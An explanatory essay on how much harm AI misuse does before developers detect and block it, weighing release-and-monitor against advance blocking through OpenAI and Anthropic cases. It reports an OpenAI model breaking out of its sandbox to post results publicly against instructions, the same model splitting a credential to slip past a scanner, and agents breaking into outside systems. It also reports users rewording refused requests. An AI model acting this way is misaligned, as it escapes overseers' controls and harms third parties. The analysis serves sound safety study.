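# How much harm AI misuse does before detection after release catches up

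## From the first misuse to an effective block

AI misuse means using an AI system for harm that its developer forbids, such as fraud, hacking, covert surveillance or work on weapons. Most people reach the leading AI models through services that the developers run themselves, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The developer can therefore refuse requests, look for abuse in the traffic and close accounts. These measures stop some misuse at the first attempt. The developer discovers much of the rest only once it is under way, then bans the accounts and adjusts its detection systems to catch similar conduct more easily. Discovery and response take time, and the people misusing the system can go on doing harm until both are complete.

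### One scam from start to finish

In this invented example, which resembles real cases, a small group uses a chatbot to run a romance scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a semi-automated romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The invented group follows the three stages that OpenAI's investigators identify in such scams: the "ping" (making cold contact), the "zing" (stirring emotion) and the "sting" (demanding money).

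| Day | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The group opens accounts and sends targets its first chatbot-written messages | First harmful use |
| 5 | The first victim pays | First financial loss |
| 9 | An automated system flags one conversation, which joins a queue | First signal |
| 12 | A reviewer reads it beside the account's other conversations and concludes that it is fraud; the developer closes the accounts | Human confirmation and ban |
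| 13 | Engineers retrain the detector on the group's conversations | Updated detector |
| 14 | The group comes back with new accounts and offers fake jobs instead of romance | Attempted return |
| 20 | Investigators connect the new accounts to the old ones, the developer closes them, and further attempts fail | Effective block |

The *detection lag* is the time from the first harmful use to the moment a defender recognises it as misuse. Here it is eleven days, from day 1 to day 12. The flag on day 9 does not end it, because nobody had looked at the conversation yet. *Response time* runs from recognition to a block that works. Here it is eight days, because the ban on day 12 was immediate but did not work.

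The reviewer's conclusion on day 12 is a *label*, a confirmed verdict that a request or transaction was or was not abusive. *Label latency* is the delay between an event and its label. It was eleven days for the group's first message and one day for a message sent on day 11. If a victim who paid on day 6 tells the police on day 41, the label latency for that payment is 35 days. Card issuers face the same delay because many of their labels arrive only when a customer disputes a charge. Engineers train detectors on labels, so the detector of day 13 reflects only the abuse that somebody had confirmed by then.

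It also reflects only romance scams. When the group switched to fake jobs, the abuse looked different and the new detector became less accurate, which specialists call *concept drift*. The *first-wave loss* from a new kind of abuse is the harm it does before defences respond. If other gangs take up the fake-job script in the same week, the money they steal counts towards that loss too.

If the group collects $1,500 a day from day 5 onwards, except on the two days when it has no accounts, it takes $10,500 before the ban and $9,000 between its return and the effective block. It takes nearly half of the money after the developer has recognised the fraud, so counting only the losses before detection would understate the damage. Nobody loses anything in the first four days, so a ban that held from day 4 could prevent the whole loss. The harm a given delay allows depends on when in the operation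 the losses occur.

### Why rare abuse produces so many false alarms

The developer could shorten the lag by lowering its detector's threshold for raising an alarm. This would reduce *false negatives* (abuse that raises no alarm) but add *false positives* (alarms about harmless use), which increase quickly when abuse is rare.

Figures from a recent detector show how quickly. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a small classifier, a program that sorts material into categories, to find hacking requests and hacking help in sessions with an AI model. They set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. At that setting it flagged 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test data. Now apply those rates to a million conversations of which one in a thousand is abusive (an assumed share,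 chosen for round numbers):

- Of the 1,000 abusive conversations, the detector flags 931 and misses 69.
- Of the 999,000 harmless ones, it flags 5%, or 49,950.
- Of the 50,881 alarms in total, 931 are real, which is about one in 55.

If abuse is ten times rarer, about one alarm in 540 is real. The example somewhat understates how well this detector performs, because the harmless sessions in the validation set were deliberately difficult and the two rates count different things, passages in one case and whole sessions in the other. The same arithmetic applies to other detectors. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked GPT-4, now an old model, to judge whether prompts were harmful, and it flagged 86.8% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the benign ones. On the same million conversations, that would mean 868 real alarms and 14,985 false ones. For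 half of all alarms to be real, a detector that catches 93.1% of abuse would have to flag fewer than one harmless conversation in a thousand.

Developers can chain detectors, using one that needs little compute to screen everything and a more accurate one to check what the first flags. If the errors of the two detectors above were independent, the chain would leave about 808 real alarms and 749 false ones. That ratio is far better, but the chain would also miss another 123 cases. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since different models often misclassify the same conversations.

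The effect of a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If each alarm sends a conversation to a reviewer who spends three minutes on it, 50,881 alarms take about 2,500 hours to review, and the queue lengthens the detection lag. If each alarm stops the reply, 49,950 people with legitimate requests get no answer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) sets a fixed limit on false alarms because a company can accept stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic.

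Misuse is easier to detect in some subjects than in others. In tests on synthetic exchanges about nuclear technology, Anthropic found that its classifier flagged almost 95% of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones. Fraud lacks the distinctive vocabulary of nuclear technology, and a swindler's love letter can read exactly like a sincere one.

Human review does not remove the errors either. Anthropic (2025) reported that in the first half of 2025 it banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans, roughly 0.15% of the total. The true share of mistaken bans may be higher, since not everyone who loses an account appeals.

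### What acts before the user gets help, and what acts after

In *refusal training*, developers train the model itself to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the examples of instructions, tactics and planning that could meaningfully enable violence. A refusal comes before the model gives any help, but a refusal alone doesn't close the account, so the user can try again. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Claude refused to produce a surveillance report for a user with links to Chinese security organs. The user then reworded the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

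Separate classifiers can then check what the user sends and what the model writes. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a system for Claude Opus 4, which at first targeted only biological weapons. The company defined which uses were prohibited, clearly permissible or in between, generated artificial examples of each, and trained classifiers on them to block prohibited uses in real time. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the system can also respond more mildly to possible spam or malware by adding instructions that steer the model's reply, though in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply altogether.

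The detector that Alfano and colleagues built also works at this point. It monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each word or part of a word, so it can raise an alarm in the middle of an answer. In a replay of recorded attacks, it lowered the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. An attack counted as blocked if the alarm came by the end of the response, so the lower rate reflects real protection only if the service withholds text until the check is complete.

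*Restricted access* also works in advance, by offering a capability only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI planned to give a group of testers first access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions of its GPT-6 Astra model.

Everything else acts after the user has received at least some help. Developers run a second round of monitoring on stored conversations. Anthropic explains that these offline systems are more accurate because they have more time and computing power for each conversation, but they do not allow the company to intervene right away. They can also analyse many conversations together. One of Anthropic's methods summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble across a whole account. The hypothetical romance scam requires this kind of analysis, because a request to make a message sound warmer looks innocent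 until it is seen alongside forty similar requests for forty different recipients. Part of the detection lag in such a case is unavoidable, because the evidence does not exist on the first day.

When an automated system at OpenAI flags an account or a conversation, trained staff assess it in context. If they find a serious enough violation, the company may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Investigators handle the more elaborate operations. They compare an account's activity with normal patterns, follow hacker forums, and try to establish who is behind it. Some leads come from outside a company's own systems. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources alongside its detection tools and enforcement team, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions reports from users. An outside tip can reveal abuse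 that every classifier missed, but it often comes after someone has already been harmed.

AI companies use what investigators learn to update their classifiers. Anthropic aims to do this within "days to weeks" for newly discovered ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. One technique is to have a language model write many variations on an observed attack and train the classifier on them. Anthropic's research found that this helps most against attacks similar to those already seen.

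Developers use these measures together, so that one may stop what another lets through. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence-in-depth. The measures follow two strategies. *Detect-then-block* lets use proceed, looks for abuse, and then bans accounts or updates filters. *Blocking at the point of use* stops a request or a response before the user receives help. The same classifier can serve either strategy, depending on whether a flag stops the answer or sends the case to a reviewer.

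With AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, detection can come too late within a single session. Pramod and colleagues define a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's or attacker's overall goal. In their example, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 of a session, collects passwords, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 25 can still prevent the theft. An alarm at message 71 would correctly identify the misuse but come too late to help this victim, although it may help protect the next one.

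### Harm before the block, and other harm

The question is how much harm people do with an AI service before its operator imposes an effective block, meaning they can no longer get the same help from that service. This is only part of the harm from AI misuse. The invented group may carry on after day 20 with another company's chatbot, or with a model that anyone can download and run without supervision, and a faster ban by the first company would not prevent that. An operation that nobody detects is never blocked, so its harm keeps accumulating. That harm appears in no published case, so totals drawn from published cases are too low.

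Blocking an operation sooner would not prevent all the harm done before the block, because people can do some of it without AI. Romance scams are much older than chatbots, and in the Indonesian case OpenAI thought that targeted advertising was a key reason people engaged. The extra harm that an AI system enables an actor to do is called *uplift*. If the invented group could have taken $1,000 a day with hand-written messages, the chatbot accounts for only $500 of its daily $1,500, and an instant block would have saved about $6,500 of the $19,500. Estimating the total therefore requires the number of operations, their length, and some idea of what the same people would have done without AI.

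There are three main positions on what developers should do about this interval. The first is that they should release the system, watch for abuse and correct it quickly, since real use reveals threats that nobody predicted and most of the early damage is limited. The second is that they should block misuse before the first harm, because a later ban doesn't help the people already hurt and some injuries can't be remedied. The third is that a delay is acceptable only if the developer can show in advance that the harm possible within it stays below a set limit.

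## The case for releasing, watching and responding

OpenAI calls its version of this position *iterative deployment*. It releases a series of gradually more capable systems, studies how people use and misuse each one, and applies the lessons to the next. The company had at first held back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of malicious uses. *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, explains why OpenAI changed its approach. The company used to expect human-level AI to arrive in one sudden jump, so it saw little to learn from weaker systems and good reason to treat them with great caution. It now expects steady progress, which would make each system the best source of lessons about the next, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The argument therefore depends on a forecast that no single release will be far more dangerous than the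 one before.

OpenAI makes exceptions to the policy. It said in the 2025 statement that some future risks might outweigh the benefits, in which case it might offer a model only to trusted users. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set a rule for three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. If a model reaches "High" capability in one of them, meaning it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. This rule was stricter than releasing and watching, but looser than the company's earlier promise. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. The update also removed persuasion from the framework, and OpenAI now handles political manipulation largely through its usage rules and investigations after release.

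OpenAI's account had shifted again by November 2026, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* listed blocking safeguards alongside monitoring. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "more caution, not less caution" (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). At the same event he defended iterative deployment. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times's reporting, he argued that contact with the real world is the only known way to make the technology safe.

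### What testing misses

Misuse is hard to foresee because it depends on the aims and circumstances of people the developer doesn't know. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator who ran propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic. He used Claude to write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president, then to score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. A tester would probably not have thought of that beforehand, and an employment contract is an ordinary thing to ask a chatbot for.

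OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence that use reveals what tests miss, though it concerns a model's conduct rather than misuse by people. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods. In one task, the model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results to a public website as well. The existing tests had not captured the problem because earlier models had given up when they met such barriers.

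OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When engineers replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. This is good evidence that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, but weaker evidence for releasing a model to the public, because OpenAI learned all this from a small group of its own employees.

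Learning from wider exposure can do more harm to outsiders. In 2026 OpenAI's agents went out of control and broke into government systems and several companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman described these incidents as lessons, 凤凰网 reported, but the organisations affected had not agreed to take part.

### Small misuse before large

Learning from misuse is more defensible if the developer can stop the misuse. A *hosted* model runs on computers the developer controls, and users never receive a copy. The developer can close accounts, switch off a feature, limit access or withdraw the model. It loses these controls once the model's weights (the numbers that define it) are public.

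Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, reviewed the April 2025 framework in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He called the framework "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks", meaning risks from AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. But he thought biological, chemical and cyber misuse was relatively low-stakes, at least for hosted models, which "can be undeployed if clearly misused". He expected that "probably small-scale misuse will happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse". This was a quick judgement, and he gave no data for it.

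A simple calculation shows what must be true for him to be right. If *n* small cases of misuse come before the first large one, and the developer notices each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it notices at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Small cases before the first large one | Chance of noticing each | Chance of at least one warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 88% |
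| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 0 | any | 0% |

Even a poor detector gives a useful warning if there are many small cases of misuse. The main objection to Stein-Perlman's argument is that there may be few such cases or none, or that they may leave no visible trace.

The most dangerous users need not start small. If a new model supplies the one skill a capable group lacks, the group's first successful use of it may be a large attack, and that attack may be over quickly. Anthropic attributes one intrusion to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data theft and extortion group. The attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so detecting them a day later would have been too late.

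Small cases can also go undetected. A careful user can spread a task over several accounts so that each request looks harmless. OpenAI's long-running model did something similar during its internal trial. When a scanner blocked a login credential, the model split the credential in two, disguised the halves and reassembled them later, so the whole credential never passed through the scanner. Detections also aren't really independent, although the calculation assumes they are. If a detector cannot recognise a certain kind of abuse, it will probably miss all twenty cases, so twenty cases give the developer no more warning than one.

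Quickly withdrawing a model or its output prevents further help, but people can still use what they already have. OpenAI quickly took down the results its model had posted publicly, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries to the same contest. Nobody was hurt in that case, but working malware would likewise remain usable after the model that wrote it was withdrawn.

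Defenders of release reply that developers can limit early misuse by opening a system to a few users first, and can make small cases easier to spot by examining whole accounts. Developers can also exempt from this approach any harm where even one success would be unacceptable. OpenAI prepares in advance for capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Stein-Perlman draws a similar distinction in a footnote about OpenAI's suggestion that a developer could cite how rarely users have got round its safeguards in the past. He finds little comfort in such a record where misuse by even a single team would be unacceptable, but says citing it might make sense where the worry is a hundred teams and a few would be tolerable.

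This reply is in tension with the claim that misuse is hard to foresee, because it requires developers to decide beforehand which misuse would be catastrophic. A reasonable answer is that the possible size of a harm is often easier to predict than its form. For example, developers could know that the invented gang robs people one at a time without foreseeing its switch from romance to fake jobs. But this answer works less well for capabilities, especially hacking, that could serve both petty and enormous crimes. OpenAI's own thresholds show how hard it is to separate catastrophic misuse from the rest. Its threshold for biology and chemistry refers to meaningful help for "novice" actors, and AI Lab Watch objects that this could mean one novice in ten thousand or all of them.

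### Seeing an operation while it is being built

Hosting a model can also let a developer spot influence operations earlier than social media companies, which usually encounter them once the posts are circulating. The people behind an operation may have used a chatbot weeks earlier to plan the campaign, choose targets and write the material. Anthropic argues that it can therefore sometimes stop an operation before it gets going. One operator in Kenya, for example, was already preparing fake grassroots posts for the 2027 general election.

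Anthropic describes its disruption of a commercial network it labels GTG-54002 as early. It traced the network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the material. Some articles were invented. For others, the network rewrote real journalists' reports with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The network had no consistent politics, which suggested to investigators that it worked for whoever paid.

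The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers. Anthropic placed the network in category two of the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far an operation's content spreads. It chose that category because the content appeared on several platforms, with no sign that it had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts.

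"Early" here means before the network had an audience. It had already been publishing for some time. Its operators registered the websites within a ten-week period in mid-2025. Anthropic dates the first signs of coordination to 11 September, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. The company's report covers a selection of notable cases that it disrupted from December 2025 onwards. If it banned this network in that period, at least eleven weeks passed between those articles and the ban.

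It is also uncertain how much the ban achieved. Anthropic observes that influence operations often fail to reach a genuine audience, and this one found few readers despite having months to do so, so it might have failed without the ban. Still, the delay seems to have done little damage, which supports responding after release whether or not the ban prevented more, though this is not the argument Anthropic emphasises. The damage could be larger than it looks, because the operators designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, an effect that would not show up in counts of likes and shares. The websites also stayed up after the Claude account was closed, so Anthropic shared identifying details with other companies that could act against them.

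Developers cannot count on seeing misuse early. Anthropic learned of the Central African radio operation from outside investigators, when the operation's material was already airing daily on FM radio. The company put the case in category four. An operation that supplies an established broadcaster has an audience from the first day, so there may be almost no period when it is "still being built".

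Even when the developer looks early, it sees only part of the operation. Anthropic says its visibility ends once a campaign goes live, and it then relies on public reporting and data from other platforms. It may be able to count the articles a user generated without knowing who read them, which makes it hard to judge whether watching and responding was enough.

### What blocking costs everyone else

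The remaining argument for release concerns people who do nothing wrong. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026) reports an October 2026 interview with Politico in which Altman argued that society should tolerate some harm in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. He would refuse a bargain that guaranteed no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad. He made an exception for catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control over AI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that Altman was telling the public to put up with the harm so that others could become rich and powerful.

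Marcus's complaint is about who bears the harms, and adding up benefits and harms does not answer it, since a person who loses her savings to a scam may have gained nothing from the chatbot. Another problem with Altman's comparison is that even if the benefits of AI far exceed the harms, a developer can block some requests and keep most of the benefits. Altman contrasted his view with one in which a single laboratory holds the technology and shares out the gains. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the rules the company proposes would apply only to the most advanced systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

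The argument is stronger for particular requests. In the earlier example of a million conversations, stopping the reply at every alarm would deny an answer to about 54 legitimate users for each abusive conversation blocked. Blocking is therefore justified only if the harm an abusive conversation would do before a later response ended it is more than about 54 times the harm of refusing one legitimate user.

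If a refusal wastes $2 worth of someone's time, a figure chosen only for illustration, the break-even point is about $107. A batch of spam that wastes a few dollars' worth of its recipients' time falls below that, while a conversation that helps a thief empty a bank account is far above it. Some refusals do much more than $2 of harm, such as refusing to help a hospital's security staff during an attack because their questions resemble an attacker's. OpenAI wants to keep such capabilities available partly because it expects some of the greatest benefits of AI to come from the same scientific and technical abilities that it tracks as dangerous.

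Better detectors weaken this argument. Blocking with the chained pair of detectors from the same example would inconvenience fewer than one legitimate user per abusive conversation, again generously assuming that their errors are independent. A developer that declined to block because of false alarms would have to reconsider as its detectors improved.

Developers also have to decide whether a model must be shown to be safe before release or shown to be dangerous before it is withheld. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised the company's 2025 statement on iterative deployment for favouring release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If misuse is mainly discovered once a model is in use, such evidence will seldom exist before release, so a developer that waited for it would almost never hold a model back.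 OpenAI has not always required that much evidence. In September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* had fallen short of the company's safety standard before any public release.

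## The case for blocking before the first harm

Developers can learn from misuse only if the first case is survivable. Suppose a gap in a model's safeguards would allow *N* equally harmful acts, and the developer closes it completely after the first. This prevents *N* − 1 of the acts, or 1 − 1/*N* of the harm. For a gap that would have let someone defraud a thousand people, that is 99.9%. But if the gap leads to a single attack that kills thousands, the response prevents none of the harm, however fast it is. People who favour blocking in advance conclude that safeguards against such attacks have to work on the day of release.

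A developer must act on forecasts when only the disaster itself would prove the danger. OpenAI says in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that past releases are an important source of information about existing risks, but that a new kind of severe harm may need significant safeguards before it has ever happened.

### Which risks OpenAI prepares for

OpenAI does not apply this reasoning to all misuse. It tracks a capability closely, and prepares safeguards before the capability arrives, only if the risk meets five criteria:

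- *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- *Net new*: without frontier AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers, using the tools of about 2021.
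- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: once the event happens, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

Without these criteria, the argument for blocking before the first harm could justify refusing almost anything, since anyone can imagine a remote catastrophe. But the criteria can also leave out real dangers. OpenAI does not include nuclear weapons among its tracked capabilities, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, though it builds its models to refuse high-risk requests about them.

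The last criterion combines two different tests: how fast a harm occurs and whether it can be repaired. An attack that stopped card payments across a continent would cause losses within seconds, too soon for detection to prevent them, but banks could restore their systems from backups and compensate many of the customers. A pathogen that spread for two weeks before anyone fell ill would cause no noticeable harm at first, and its makers might spend months preparing, during which detection could still stop them. But once doctors noticed the disease, they could not undo the infections or bring back the people it killed. The lack of a remedy is therefore a stronger reason for blocking in advance than a harm's speed.

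For each tracked area OpenAI sets two thresholds of capability:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates entire operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
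| AI that improves AI | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model can fully automate AI research, for example by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

When a model reaches High capability, OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. When a model reaches Critical capability, they must also do so during development, and OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

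Even these rules do not always require blocking at the point of use. OpenAI can justify a release by arguing that users cannot get the dangerous help, or that the people with access will not misuse it. It can also argue that monitors will catch malicious users within "an acceptable time frame", before they do "an unacceptable scale of harm". This last argument is detect-then-block, with the detectors in place before launch. AI Lab Watch objects that the framework is not "much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not specify how much assurance safeguards must provide.

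### The first model at the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its Astra model. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model broadly after judging the safeguards sufficient.

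Refusals, one of those safeguards, don't stop every attempt. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help when OpenAI tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and classifiers and later monitoring provide further protection. But a developer that relies on several imperfect barriers only reduces the chance of a first success, so it also needs a plan for responding to one.

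OpenAI judged Astra by the thresholds in its April 2025 framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise that framework to cover safeguards throughout training and release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. It sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the top two risk tiers for biology and hacking closely follow the wording of High and Critical. The newer document also covers manipulation, for which OpenAI still favours monitoring after release.

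### What classifiers stopped in biology, and what they let through

Four biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report show what blocking at the point of use can do. The people involved were working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and says it is not claiming that they intended harm. It regards the cases as evidence that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" evade its access controls for research with both peaceful and military uses, but not as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

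In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher outside the United States who was using Claude to study how a highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create one. The researcher disguised their location and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of work, all the messages went through Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model could have given.

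This case is good evidence for blocking. If Anthropic had relied on detection alone, the researcher could have used its strongest models for weeks. The size of the benefit is less certain because it depends on Anthropic's own estimate of what each model would have contributed.

Another user had Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The proposal concerned genes that help these viruses evade the immune system. Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The classifiers did not block the work, because its explicit aim was to weaken a virus. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or enhance the virus's defences. The user had reached Claude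 through a reseller's account with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

An hour-long conversation leaves almost no time for an investigation, so only a check during the conversation could have withheld this help. But harm may not follow quickly from a short conversation with an AI system. A grant application injures nobody, and the laboratory work this one proposed would take far longer than an hour, so authorities could still intervene if they learned of it.

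The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One built an atlas of venom toxins and a program to optimise their properties. The stated purpose was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas also covered molecules that could paralyse. The second redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to describe some of the material vaguely in progress reports.

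Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design. The company built it to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were specialists working on new compounds. Anthropic banned their accounts in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions.

### Why Anthropic wants to check the user

A classifier that sees only text must treat identical requests from a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher the same way. Making it better at recognising the subject does not help, because both requests are about the same subject. Anthropic concludes that a classifier in such fields cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm. It believes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through restricted-access programmes for trusted users. Filters would still guard the most dangerous material,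 and information about accounts and institutions would help establish which users were legitimate. Anthropic would also need to retain some data to identify misuse by people it had admitted.

Identity checks do not reveal intent either. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution. Some scientists may not know what their own work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. An honest scientist in such a programme could pass an interview about their purpose. Vetting still helps somewhat, by making users traceable and making it harder for banned users to return under new names.

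Excluding whole institutions would be simpler, but it would mostly stop harmless science. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian research.

### Restricted release in cybersecurity

Anthropic had already restricted a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, announcing it on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave access first to companies responsible for widely used infrastructure, including Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco, so that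 their defenders would have a head start.

When Anthropic expanded the programme, it still did not offer such capabilities to everyone. It said a general release needed safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. These safeguards had to stop attackers without blocking defenders, even though the two groups often need the same help.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a Mythos-level model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with restrictions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and some attempts to copy its abilities, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The company could therefore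 release the model widely without offering its most dangerous abilities to every user.

SecurityBrief Asia reported that Fable 5 fell back on the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Anthropic had set the safeguards cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests. Biologists and security researchers probably encounter the fallback far more often than other users do, because most people never ask about viruses or software flaws.

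None of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of copying. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work. Fable 5 had been public for less than three of the nine months the report covers. Some attackers may have found older models good enough, and any who misused Fable 5 without being detected would not appear in the report.

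Access has since widened. According to an October update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), security professionals who qualify can apply for one of three levels of access, with classifiers that block less of their work.

### The price of a refusal

Blocking in advance is sure to burden legitimate users, but it may not prevent any harm. Anthropic accepted that burden for Fable 5's biology safeguards because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. Suppose the safeguards refuse a million legitimate requests in a year, at an average cost of $500 each, or $500 million in total. If the catastrophe would cost $200 billion, near the bottom of OpenAI's range for severe harm, blocking is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of that catastrophe over the year by more than 0.25 percentage points.

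Nobody has measured that reduction, and all the figures in the calculation are assumptions. Refusals could also cost much more than $500 million if they delayed a vaccine or left hospitals open to attack. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt defensive security work and even tasks that seemed unrelated to cybersecurity.

Developers can keep the safeguard and reduce its burden on legitimate users. Passing a request to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, gives these users some help instead of none. Trusted access can restore the rest of that help, though a scientist at a small or unfamiliar institution may struggle to qualify.

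### If another model will help

A block prevents harm only if the user cannot get equally good help elsewhere. The bird flu researcher used weaker versions of Claude, and in another of Anthropic's cases, the operator of a reseller platform used a competitor's model for prompts that Claude would refuse. The benefit of a block therefore depends on how much more the blocked model would have helped than the best available substitute. That difference can be large when a model is far ahead of its rivals, but it shrinks as they catch up.

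Even a temporary advantage can help defenders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI to fix weaknesses before the same abilities become widely available to attackers. Once an organisation has fixed a flaw, an attacker with a newer model cannot exploit that flaw there. This makes a delay of a few months more valuable in cybersecurity than in biology, where no software update can protect a population from a new pathogen. In biology, blocking depends more on other developers doing the same. Anthropic says its peers have taken similar steps with their own frontier biology capabilities.

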